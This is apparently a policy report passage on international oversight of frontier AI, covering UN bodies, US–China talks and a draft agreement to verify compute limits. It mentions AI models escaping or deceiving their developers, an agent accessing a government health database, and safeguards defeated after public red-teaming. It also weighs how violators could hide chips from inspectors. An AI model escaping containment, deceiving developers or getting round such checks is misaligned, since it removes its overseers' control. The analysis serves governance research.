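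Cyberattacks are a more urgent problem but harder to discuss, because a good test of a model's hacking ability can also help train a model to hack, and the two governments hack each other. They could warn each other about criminal groups, or share details of a flaw in widely used software once a patch is ready. Another reason to talk is that, with mistrust so deep, either country could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation, according to material from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy.

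MacCarthy and Schonander would also have the United States and China exchange methods for making models do what people intend and for preventing errors such as faulty code. Both kinds of method make a model easier to sell, so sharing them would help a rival compete. The United States might accept this for methods that mainly stop models from escaping or deceiving their developers, since an escaped Chinese model could attack American computers too, but it has much less reason to help Chinese companies write better code.

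## Could the United Nations or a new organisation oversee frontier AI?

The talks between the United States and China leave out the other 191 members of the United Nations, although an escaped model could attack computers in any of them. Most of those governments have no frontier developer to regulate and nobody to test models for them, so they depend on what two countries and a few companies choose to disclose. The UN now offers them scientific advice and a forum for discussion, but neither it nor any other international body can inspect a developer.

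### The panel and the Global Dialogue

In 2024 the UN's members agreed to create two bodies for AI, and the General Assembly set them up in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from all five UN regions. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly two-day meeting of governments, companies, scientists and campaigners. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) explains that the Dialogue is a "non-negotiating format", so it cannot draft a treaty, and that the UN gave it no new money from the regular budget.

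The panel presented its preliminary report at the first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. According to Tanner and colleagues, it found that the capacity of AI agents to handle software tasks doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. At that rate, capacity would grow threefold to eightfold in the year before the next report. The panel also publishes shorter briefs, which helps it keep up. One described the Hugging Face attack about two months after it happened.

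Before the meeting, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The two priorities overlap, because a government without engineers cannot test a model or respond to an attack. But most capacity-building provides computing power and training in how to use AI, which would not help anyone contain a model in a Californian data centre. Many governments probably see containment as a job for the countries where the developers are based.

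Some experts at a Brookings forum in July thought the meeting was the first real opportunity for poorer countries to influence AI governance, while others found its discussion abstract. The General Assembly has authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

### Is the panel independent?

The panel's members serve as individuals, but the General Assembly appointed them from a list drawn up by the Secretary-General. The United States voted against the appointments. In July, Tucker, Dignum and three colleagues argued in an article listed by Tanner and colleagues that the preliminary report does not establish the panel's independence. In its statement to the Geneva meeting, the EU said it was "critical" that the panel could work free of external pressure (EEAS, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026).

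Governments could put pressure on the panel because they will decide whether to renew its three-year mandate. The panel avoids some quarrels with them by making no policy recommendations. But in September its co-chair, Bengio, asked the Security Council to support licensing of frontier AI, which gives any government that opposes licensing an excuse to dismiss the panel's evidence as advocacy.

The panel also depends on companies, since developers mostly choose which test results to share, and it would do so even if it faced no political pressure. A legal right to see developers' incident reports and test results would therefore do more for the panel's independence than stricter membership rules.

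### The Security Council hears from the companies

On 23 September 2026 France, which held the Security Council presidency that month, convened the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026). The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at that year's General Assembly debate, up from five four years earlier.

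*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* contained the most demanding proposals. He called for governments to license frontier AI as they do medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, and to require liability insurance. Developers would have to convince independent experts that a system was safe both to train and to deploy.

The three executives who spoke asked for less than Bengio did, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and a rapid system for reporting incidents. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and wanted states to be able to verify each other's commitments. Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face was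 the victim of the July attack, suggested making developers share full records of what their agents do. He was more worried about a few companies and countries having powerful AI than about the technology itself, and wanted more open-source models. The executives' proposals would all give governments more information, but only Bengio's licence would let a regulator refuse to permit a model.

The Security Council can adopt decisions that bind every UN member. In 2004, its Resolution 1540 required all states to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state actors. A similar resolution could require states to outlaw the use of AI to develop such weapons, which would put Amodei's first suggestion into effect faster than a treaty would.

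A resolution on frontier AI in general has almost no chance, because the United States can veto it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He also saw no grounds for pausing development or restricting it through new global structures, according to the Turkish news agency report *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*. *Are global controls needed for AI?* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that China does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework. China risks little by taking this position while the United States is certain to block such oversight.

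### Four hundred researchers and a one-year deadline

On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter asking for an international body to set standards for containing AI models capable of cyberattacks and to keep a registry, eventually public, of serious security incidents. Developers would at first isolate such models from outside networks, under independent oversight, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

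Yann LeCun did not sign the letter. He has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures, not signs of an existential risk. Even if he is right, a containment standard is a sensible remedy for engineering failures, so his argument is a better objection to Bengio's licence than to the letter.

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had already suggested a "technology stability board" that would regulate testing and release and collect incident reports, according to *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Riehl, 2026). The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries set up in 2009 after the banking crisis. That board's standards are not legally binding, but its members have agreed to implement them and review one another's progress. A similar board for AI would not need a treaty, but it would need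 national regulators with power over developers, and the United States has no such regulator at the federal level.

In September, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that voluntary pauses that are "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied" would not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). On 23 November, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, he asked governments to develop a framework within a year for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He suggested they start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

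Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet the November 2027 deadline. An agreement to report AI incidents could be ready by then, but an international licensing system almost certainly could not. Governments wrote the 1986 convention on reporting nuclear accidents within five months of the Chernobyl disaster. But the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened more than three years after President Eisenhower proposed it, and the treaty that gave its inspectors their main job took effect only in 1970.

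### China's organisation and America's partnership

China and the United States have built separate groups of partners. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. The US State Department launched Pax Silica, a partnership to secure supplies of chips, AI technology and minerals, in December 2025.

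| | UN Global Dialogue | WAICO | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads it | General Assembly | China | United States |
| Who takes part | All 193 UN members | 37 states by August 2026, none of them Western | 24 signatories by June 2026, including the EU |
| What it offers | A hearing, and the panel's evidence | Training, technology and a say in its rules | Supply-chain partnerships and some American funding |
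| What it requires of frontier developers | Nothing | Nothing so far | Nothing |

SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Iran among WAICO's members. Ten of the 29 original signatories were African, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), although some participants at the Brookings forum dismissed the organisation as an exercise in optics with few African members.

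According to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, the founding agreement takes effect after only three countries ratify it, and it restricts the organisation to civilian AI. Two-thirds of the members must be present for a decision. Members try to reach consensus, but if they fail, a two-thirds majority of those voting is enough. With 37 members, 25 would need to be present, and 17 votes could carry a decision. China therefore has no formal veto, though members who rely on its models and training will be reluctant to outvote it.

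Addressing AI risks is one of the agreement's purposes, but most of the organisation's work will be on access to AI. President Xi also offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, according to The Decoder's *China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization is President Xi's clearest play*. That is 1,000 places a year, shared among most of the world's countries. The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* in Shanghai, published by Jiemian (2026), urges leading companies to develop AI "with prudence" and equip their models with guardrails, but does not specify any test they have to pass.

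Pax Silica does even less for safety. At its June summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of using AI for economic growth. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who presented it, said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). The department has offered between $1 million and $50 million for each of three projects to speed chips and minerals through customs, starting in Panama. Many members mainly want assurance that they can keep using American models, after the US government held back Anthropic's Fable 5.

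Kazakhstan has joined both groups. This makes sense for a country without a frontier developer, since it can get training from one and investment from the other. But neither group would warn it if a model escaped.

### Assessing the science: the climate panel

A new body could do several jobs, each of which has a historical model. For scientific assessment, the model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988. Because governments approve the IPCC's summaries, they find it hard to disown the findings later. The process is slow, with five to seven years between full assessments.

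AI moves too fast for a panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but access to evidence is a bigger difference between the two fields. Climate scientists rely largely on public measurements of temperature, ice and sea level that others can check, whereas much of the important evidence about frontier AI is on companies' servers. The UN already has a scientific panel on AI, so it needs better access to that evidence more than it needs another panel.

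### Setting standards: civil aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency founded in 1947, sets technical standards for flying. A country that does not follow a standard has to tell the others how its rules differ. Governments supervise the airlines, and the agency audits governments' supervision of aviation.

The system works because aircraft need permission to land. The United States does not let airlines add American routes if their home country's regulator fails to meet the agency's standards, so other governments have a commercial reason to supervise their airlines properly. Investigators have also studied crashes for decades and passed on what they learned.

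A model that a developer uses only internally never has to enter another country, so other countries have nothing to refuse. Standards for AI would also be harder to write, because nobody yet knows how to make a highly capable model reliably follow its developer's intentions. Engineers know a good deal about isolating computers from networks, so containment, the subject of the researchers' letter, is a good place to start.

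The body that the International Dialogues on AI Safety proposed in Venice would eventually audit countries' rules, as the aviation agency does. Gardels reports that the scientists also suggested the body could later enforce its standards through incentives and penalties.

### Inspecting developers: the nuclear agency

The IAEA's inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. They can do this largely by keeping accounts of the material, because uranium and plutonium are scarce and measurable. They treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, so they know how much missing material matters. A model's weights, by contrast, are a file that a thief can copy without removing the original. AI inspectors would need other methods, and chips are the part of AI development most like nuclear material.

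The political difference may be more serious. The agency's full inspections apply to countries that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their facilities to open. An AI inspectorate would have to examine the most powerful countries first, because they host the frontier developers.

The United States would be very unlikely to admit inspectors answerable to the whole UN without a treaty that gave it something valuable in return, such as equal access to Chinese laboratories. Until 11 October 2026, the Trump administration blocked American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models for testing, even though Britain is one of America's closest allies.

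Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose halting dangerous advances in AI capability while preserving access to current, safe applications in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Enforcing the halt would require the strictest inspections of any proposal discussed here, and the two countries that host nearly all the leading developers would have to give up the most.

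### Joint research: CERN

Twelve European countries founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954. They pooled their money because modern accelerators were too expensive for most of them to build alone. Sharing the results was easy, since the discoveries had no obvious military or commercial use, and the founding convention requires the laboratory to publish them.

Companies already spend far more on frontier AI than CERN spends on physics. CERN's annual budget is a little over a billion Swiss francs, a fraction of what the hardware in xAI's Colossus was worth in early 2025. A joint laboratory that tried to build the world's best model would therefore cost a great deal. Because frontier AI has both beneficial and harmful uses, the laboratory would also have to either keep its results secret or share them with everyone, including criminals.

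A laboratory that only did safety research would be more practical. It could develop better ways to contain models and tests that models do not recognise as tests, and publish most of what it learned. Open-weight models would be enough for part of the work, but developers would have to let the researchers use some of their strong models for the rest.

### Sharing the benefits

The nuclear agency also helps poorer countries use nuclear technology, for example to treat cancer and control insect pests. This help is part of the bargain behind the inspections. The bargain has lasted partly because the help is cheap for the countries that provide it, and because equipment such as a radiotherapy machine is of little use in building a bomb.

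Computing power is harder to share. Chips that run a hospital's diagnostic software can also help train a dangerous model, and they need electricity and have to be replaced after a few years. Access to a model over the internet is cheaper and easier to monitor, but the supplier can cut it off. Participants in the Barbados summit proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies pay for regional pools of chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Access to a regional pool would be harder to cut off than an account with a foreign company, and the pool's managers could monitor large users.

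### A small club or every country?

A club of states that host frontier developers could act faster than the UN because it could start with two members and would not need wording that satisfies 193 governments. Members could also discuss security weaknesses that nobody would reveal to every government, several of which run hacking operations.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group shows how such a club can work. Seven countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, started it in 1975, after India tested a nuclear device. They agreed on rules for nuclear exports, and because they controlled most of the supply, other countries had to accept those rules. Many developing countries resented the group as a cartel.

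They would have stronger reasons to resent an AI club. A model that escapes from a test in California can disable a hospital in Zambia as easily as one in San Francisco, and the Zambian hospital will probably have fewer people to repair the damage. Guterres made a similar point in Barbados, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026). He said that countries have unequal means of dealing with the dangers and that those exposed to AI should have a voice in decisions about it.

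Poorer countries may also have more to gain from AI. Sharma and Munga (2026), in *South-South AI Collaboration*, describe governments from Nairobi to Jakarta that treat it as a practical tool for economic development and public services. A limit on capability could delay a medical system that would be a convenience in a city with many doctors but the only specialist within reach of a remote village, and the people who set the limit might never have considered such villages.

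These countries have little protection if the hosts ignore them. Camelli and de Mooij cite figures showing that more than 150 countries have no AI computing hub, and that American and Chinese companies operate over 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI. At the start of 2026, 118 countries took no part in international initiatives on AI governance. A club's rules could easily become conditions for using its members' models, so outside countries would have to follow rules they did not help write. The rules might also protect the members' own companies from new competitors. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants every country to be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms.

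The hosts also need the cooperation of countries outside the club, because a developer that disliked the club's rules could build its next data centre in one of them, and anyone can run an open-weight model in any country with enough chips. A limit that only the present hosts observed might work for a few years, but probably not after the necessary chips and methods had spread.

A vote of all 193 countries would be a poor way to decide whether to stop a training run, because the host countries would ignore a result they disagreed with. The IAEA's 35-member board is a better model. It reserves some seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology and fills the rest by regional election. An AI body could also require a majority in each group to approve new standards, so that neither could impose rules on the other. Inspectors could protect commercial and security secrets by telling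 the board only whether a developer had met the standard.

The hosts would still have to join, and the United States currently refuses. Participants at the Brookings forum doubted that the UN could achieve much unless Washington and Beijing first cooperated on something specific, such as responding to incidents involving open-weight models. If their new incident channel works, the two governments could send a short version of each warning to every country at risk. They could also send full reports to the UN's scientific panel once the danger had passed, giving it some of the evidence it lacks without a new organisation.

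## Could an agreement to limit frontier AI be verified and enforced?

The incident channel between Washington and Beijing commits each side only to sending warnings. Under an agreement to limit frontier AI, each would also have to convince the other that it was not secretly training a forbidden model. One of the most detailed plans for this is a draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants to delay superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe. They accept that governments lack the political will to sign it, but the text is specific enough to show which parts of an agreement would work.

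### What the draft would forbid

The draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. It would also ban further training of existing models with more than 10²³ FLOP, though people could still use them. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre, and could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. The ban is this strict because nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model, and Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as guesses.

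Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a declared facility. The drafters calculate that 16 H100s would take about two years to reach the banned level, so a small unmonitored cluster would be of little use for breaking the rules.

An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A country that suspected a hidden data centre could request a challenge inspection. If the council approved the request, the host would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. But because approval requires consensus, either power could veto an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the inspected state no such veto, though no country has ever used its challenge inspections (Scher 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*).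 The draft agreement partly makes up for the veto by forbidding each power to interfere with the other's satellites and similar surveillance. Each would therefore rely mainly on its own intelligence services to detect cheating by the other.

### What each check can show

Within 120 days, each country would submit a register of its large clusters, listing the location, type and number of their chips, with serial numbers where available. Inspectors could check it against the sales records of the few companies that make such chips. Smuggled chips would be harder to account for, and Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. A register exposes few commercial secrets, but it shows a rival where the country's computing power is and how much it has, which would also help the rival plan an attack. The method is ready to use and has a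 precedent in a 1991 treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates and site diagrams of their strategic weapons.

Inspectors inside a data centre could count the chips and check what they were doing. With current methods, training requires chips to exchange data much faster than running a finished model does, so slow network cables would rule out large training runs. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the operator's declared work and compare the results. These checks would reveal the most confidential information. For a run above 10²² FLOP, the operator would have to show inspectors all the training code and data, although they could not keep copies. Military sites could admit fewer foreigners and use more automatic monitoring, which would be a sensible concession but would also make those sites more attractive for cheating.

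Stationing inspectors is routine in other industries. The US nuclear regulator keeps full-time inspectors at every commercial power plant, and the IAEA has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras around the world. Methods for verifying what a chip is computing are less mature. Where those methods fell short, the draft would require operators to switch the chips off. Inspectors can already confirm that chips are off, but this leaves expensive hardware idle.

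Satellites can find large undeclared data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the lower limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. A site of that size needs cooling towers or chillers that look out of place on a fairly small building. In one test, software analysing satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below. Satellite monitoring requires no permission and exposes no code, and governments have used it to check compliance with arms treaties since the 1970s.

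Electricity records can help inspectors find data centres, which draw a steady load day and night. Aluminium smelters and cryptocurrency mines do too, so inspectors might also have to visit them. Utilities already keep these records, which reveal little about a company's technology, but a government that wanted to cheat could order its utilities to falsify them.

Hardware attestation would reduce the need for visits. A secure component in each chip would produce a signed record of where the chip was or what kind of work it was doing, and inspectors could check the signature from abroad. The record could leave out the code and data, so a company would reveal less than it would to a visiting inspector. Today's chips are probably not secure enough to stop a government from faking the records. Scher and colleagues, relying on a 2024 estimate, expect a robust version to take two to five years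 to develop. Retrofitting existing chips might take another year or two, and inspectors would have to find the chips first.

Interviews and whistleblowers can reveal a project that no instrument would detect, and both could be used now. The US securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft would add asylum for people who report violations and for their families. An interviewee's government might insist on sitting in to protect military or commercial secrets, which would discourage honest answers about its own projects. If AI systems did most of the work on a project, there would also be fewer employees who could report it.

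### How many chips a forbidden run needs

Whether these checks are good enough depends on how many chips a violator would have to hide. Each of Northlight's chips in the earlier example was about as fast as an H100 and performed about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days (10¹⁵ operations a second at 40% use). A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time would need about 32,000 such chips, more than three times the smallest number that satellites can reliably find.

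An agreement becomes harder to verify and enforce as developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year, so a violator would need only about 1,200 chips after three years. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of a factor of ten each year, with an 80% chance that it is between two and fifty. The table shows how many chips a 90-day run would need to match the capability of a 10²⁶ FLOP model trained with today's methods.

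| Yearly fall in compute needed | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 16,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Threefold | 11,000 | 3,600 | 1,200 |
| Tenfold | 3,200 | 320 | 32 |
| Fiftyfold | 640 | 13 | Less than 1 |

At the tenfold rate, by the end of the third year, a cluster of 16 chips, the largest that the draft leaves unmonitored, could do the same job in six months. Inspectors could still verify that nobody had performed 10²⁶ operations, but they could no longer infer from this whether anybody had trained a model that capable.

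The evidence on how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls is poor. A study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), found that the compute needed for pre-training halved every 8.4 months, or about 2.7-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, also from older research. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models and gives a median of about tenfold a year, but describes the method as "quite unreliable". The highest estimate, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, is based on the least compute that any model has used to reach each level of capability. Tenfold is a reasonable figure to plan with because it is meant to include post-training, which the older estimates mostly miss.

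Small clusters may benefit less than the table suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that save more compute in larger training runs. Some of the fall in required compute also comes from better data and from distillation, which would help a secret laboratory catch up with the frontier but not pass it. An agreement that stopped the frontier from advancing would probably slow the fall as well, though nobody knows by how much.

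### Where the checks fail first

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals by dividing verification into three problems. The first is acquisition, or keeping newly made chips from reaching uncontrolled owners. The second is detection, or finding chips that are already hidden. The third is escape, in which the owner of monitored chips uses them for a forbidden purpose.

They think governments could solve the acquisition problem with present technology. Three companies make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the other steps in making the chips are just as concentrated, so inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared site. If that failed, governments could halt production. The escape problem also has a reliable last resort, since inspectors can have a data centre's power cut if they cannot tell what it is doing.

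Detection has no such fallback, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect it to fail first. Below about 10,000 H100s, a data centre looks increasingly like an ordinary commercial building and uses no more electricity than many such buildings. Public data link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest but would leave about a million unaccounted for. Most of those are probably in legitimate use, but a violator today would need only about 3% of them for a 10²⁶ FLOP run. Inspectors could not rule out a site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s if a government were concealing it.

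The 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. Even so, the margin is small. The number of chips in the example would fall below 10,000 in about 20 months if compute needs fell by a factor of two each year, 13 months if they fell by a factor of three, and six months if they fell by a factor of ten.

A higher limit would be easier to check at first. Two of the other proposals would ban only training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, and a run of that size would take about 320,000 chips for 90 days. But this limit would permit much stronger models, and at the tenfold rate, after 18 months a violator could match a model trained at the limit with fewer than 10,000 chips.

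Controlling new chips would help over time, because AI chips typically last only a few years and a violator could not replace hidden ones as they wore out. On most estimates, however, the number of chips a violator would need falls faster than hidden chips wear out. Governments would therefore gain a lot by starting to track chips before they agree on any limit.

### Policing research

A limit on compute becomes less effective as methods improve, so the draft would also restrict research. It would ban work that makes general-purpose models substantially more capable or cheaper to train, as well as work on more efficient AI chips, but would still allow research on specific uses such as drug discovery. Scher lists 28 ways to verify such a ban, from audits and search warrants to sting operations and lie detectors, although scientists have not established that lie detectors work for screening.

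Research leaves much less physical evidence than training does. Scher cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. No known method could find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret laboratory would eventually need more chips to find out which of its ideas were useful.

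If the laboratory tried to use a declared data centre for this, inspectors could catch it by reviewing the training code for unfamiliar methods. An AI system could do most of the review and pass on only suspected violations, so that the laboratory's other code stayed private. Someone would still have to make sure that the reviewing system was competent and that nobody had tricked it. The laboratory could avoid the review by using only hidden chips. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

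Governments could also monitor researchers. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people matter for frontier research, and guesses that a criminal ban on their work would cut the total effort to 1–10% of its previous level. This is speculative, but most scientists would probably change fields rather than risk prison. A ban would be much harder to police once AI systems could do the research, because a violator would then need only chips and a copy of a capable model. Developers are already automating parts of this work, so a research ban becomes harder to enforce with each year of delay.

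Such a ban would also restrict people who have done nothing dangerous. Some of Scher's options would put monitoring software on researchers' computers or require their papers to be reviewed before publication. He warns that governments could use these powers for political repression. Negotiators could leave research out and limit only compute, but that limit would probably lose much of its value within a few years.

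### Missile defences and ozone

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, show how differently verification can work.

| | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Montreal Protocol | Draft AI agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main check | Each side's satellites and other surveillance | Countries' yearly reports on production and trade | Registers, inspectors and national intelligence |
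| Response to a breach | Talks in a joint commission, or withdrawal | Help to comply, then warnings and loss of treaty privileges | Sanctions, loss of chips and, as a last resort, force |
| Notice needed to leave | Six months | One year, after an initial four years | One year, and the country must give up its large clusters |

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had no inspectors and did not need them for its main purpose, because the radars it restricted were large enough for satellites to see. In 1983 American satellites spotted one near the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow it. The Soviet government admitted the breach only in 1989. The United States had time to argue for six years because the radar was unfinished, but an illegal training run might be over in three months, before a similar dispute could be resolved.

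Either side could unilaterally leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its "supreme interests". The United States gave notice in December 2001 and left in June 2002. President Bush said that the treaty hindered defence against terrorists and hostile states. The United States faced no formal penalty. The draft AI agreement contains almost the same clause, which would let each country decide for itself whether it had grounds to leave.

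The ozone agreement relies on countries to report their own figures, but scientists can check the global total by measuring the gases in the atmosphere. In 2018 they reported an unexpected rise in emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, and later traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities took action. A secret training run releases nothing comparable for distant instruments to measure.

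No country has left the Montreal Protocol, partly because members restrict trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with non-members and richer countries help poorer ones pay to switch to substitutes. The draft AI agreement copies the trade restrictions by making it hard for non-members to buy AI chips. But a country that gave up more capable AI would have no substitute for it, so it would have a stronger reason to cheat or leave.

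### When the limits would end

The draft has no end date. Its drafters suggest that governments might lift the limits after researchers had spent years solving problems in controlling AI, or once there was a closely monitored international project to develop it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looks at how to write such conditions. None of the treaties he surveyed specified in advance the conditions for ending all the restrictions.

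A good condition for lifting the limits has to reflect the real danger and be easy to verify, and these aims conflict. An expert council could judge the danger directly, but governments might not want to give it that much power. The absence of serious AI incidents would be easier to check, but someone who wanted to keep the limits could deliberately cause one. Safety tests can also mislead. Finke describes a case in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to defeat a model's safeguards, and none found a method that worked on all ten forbidden requests. After the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

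Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. This is easier to accept than an indefinite ban, since governments can leave the hardest question, when to relax the limits, until later. But companies could spend the five years lobbying for the limits to expire and preparing to race once they did.

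Finke would also let a country leave early, with four months' notice, because a developer has built a frontier data centre in about that time. If a country outside the agreement started to build one, members could respond before it caught up. The draft's 12-month notice period would give the remaining members longer to prepare, but a government that feared falling behind would be tempted to break the rules instead of waiting a year. Finke would drop the right to leave if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

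### Penalties, and who would pay for them

If the draft's council found a violation, it could impose extra monitoring, make the offending country give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which range from cyberattacks on a project to military strikes on its data centres. Because the council decides by consensus, it could not act against the United States or China without that country's consent.

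Any member could, however, take protective action on its own if it had credible evidence of a serious violation and, except in an emergency, had tried milder measures first. The others would promise not to treat a proportionate action as aggression. A nuclear power whose data centre had been bombed would be unlikely to keep that promise. Enforcement between the two largest members would therefore depend on much the same threat of sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe.

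Much of the harm from enforcement would fall on people who had not broken the agreement. Sanctions hurt exporters in the countries that impose them and ordinary consumers in the country they target. Shutting down a data centre would harm every business that rented computers there. If the US government took a company's chips, the Constitution would require it to pay compensation, so taxpayers would bear part of the cost. A military strike would endanger people working at or living near the site, and retaliation could spread the harm much further. National laws would punish individual researchers, but a researcher in a secret state project might be following orders from the government responsible for enforcing the law.

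Damage to reputation would fall more directly on the government that cheated. Finke expects fear of this damage to be the main reason to comply if neither side can shut down the other's chips. This deterrent works best on countries that need continued trade and future agreements. A government that expected a secret project to give it a decisive advantage might care much less about its reputation, which wouldn't suffer until someone discovered the project.

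Scher and colleagues mention a stronger option that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches in each other's large clusters, so that if either tried to leave the agreement, the other could permanently disable its chips at once, without bombing them. But each government, and any hacker who gained control of a switch, could also disable computers that the other country's banks and hospitals might depend on. Neither government is likely to accept that risk unless it fears uncontrolled AI even more.
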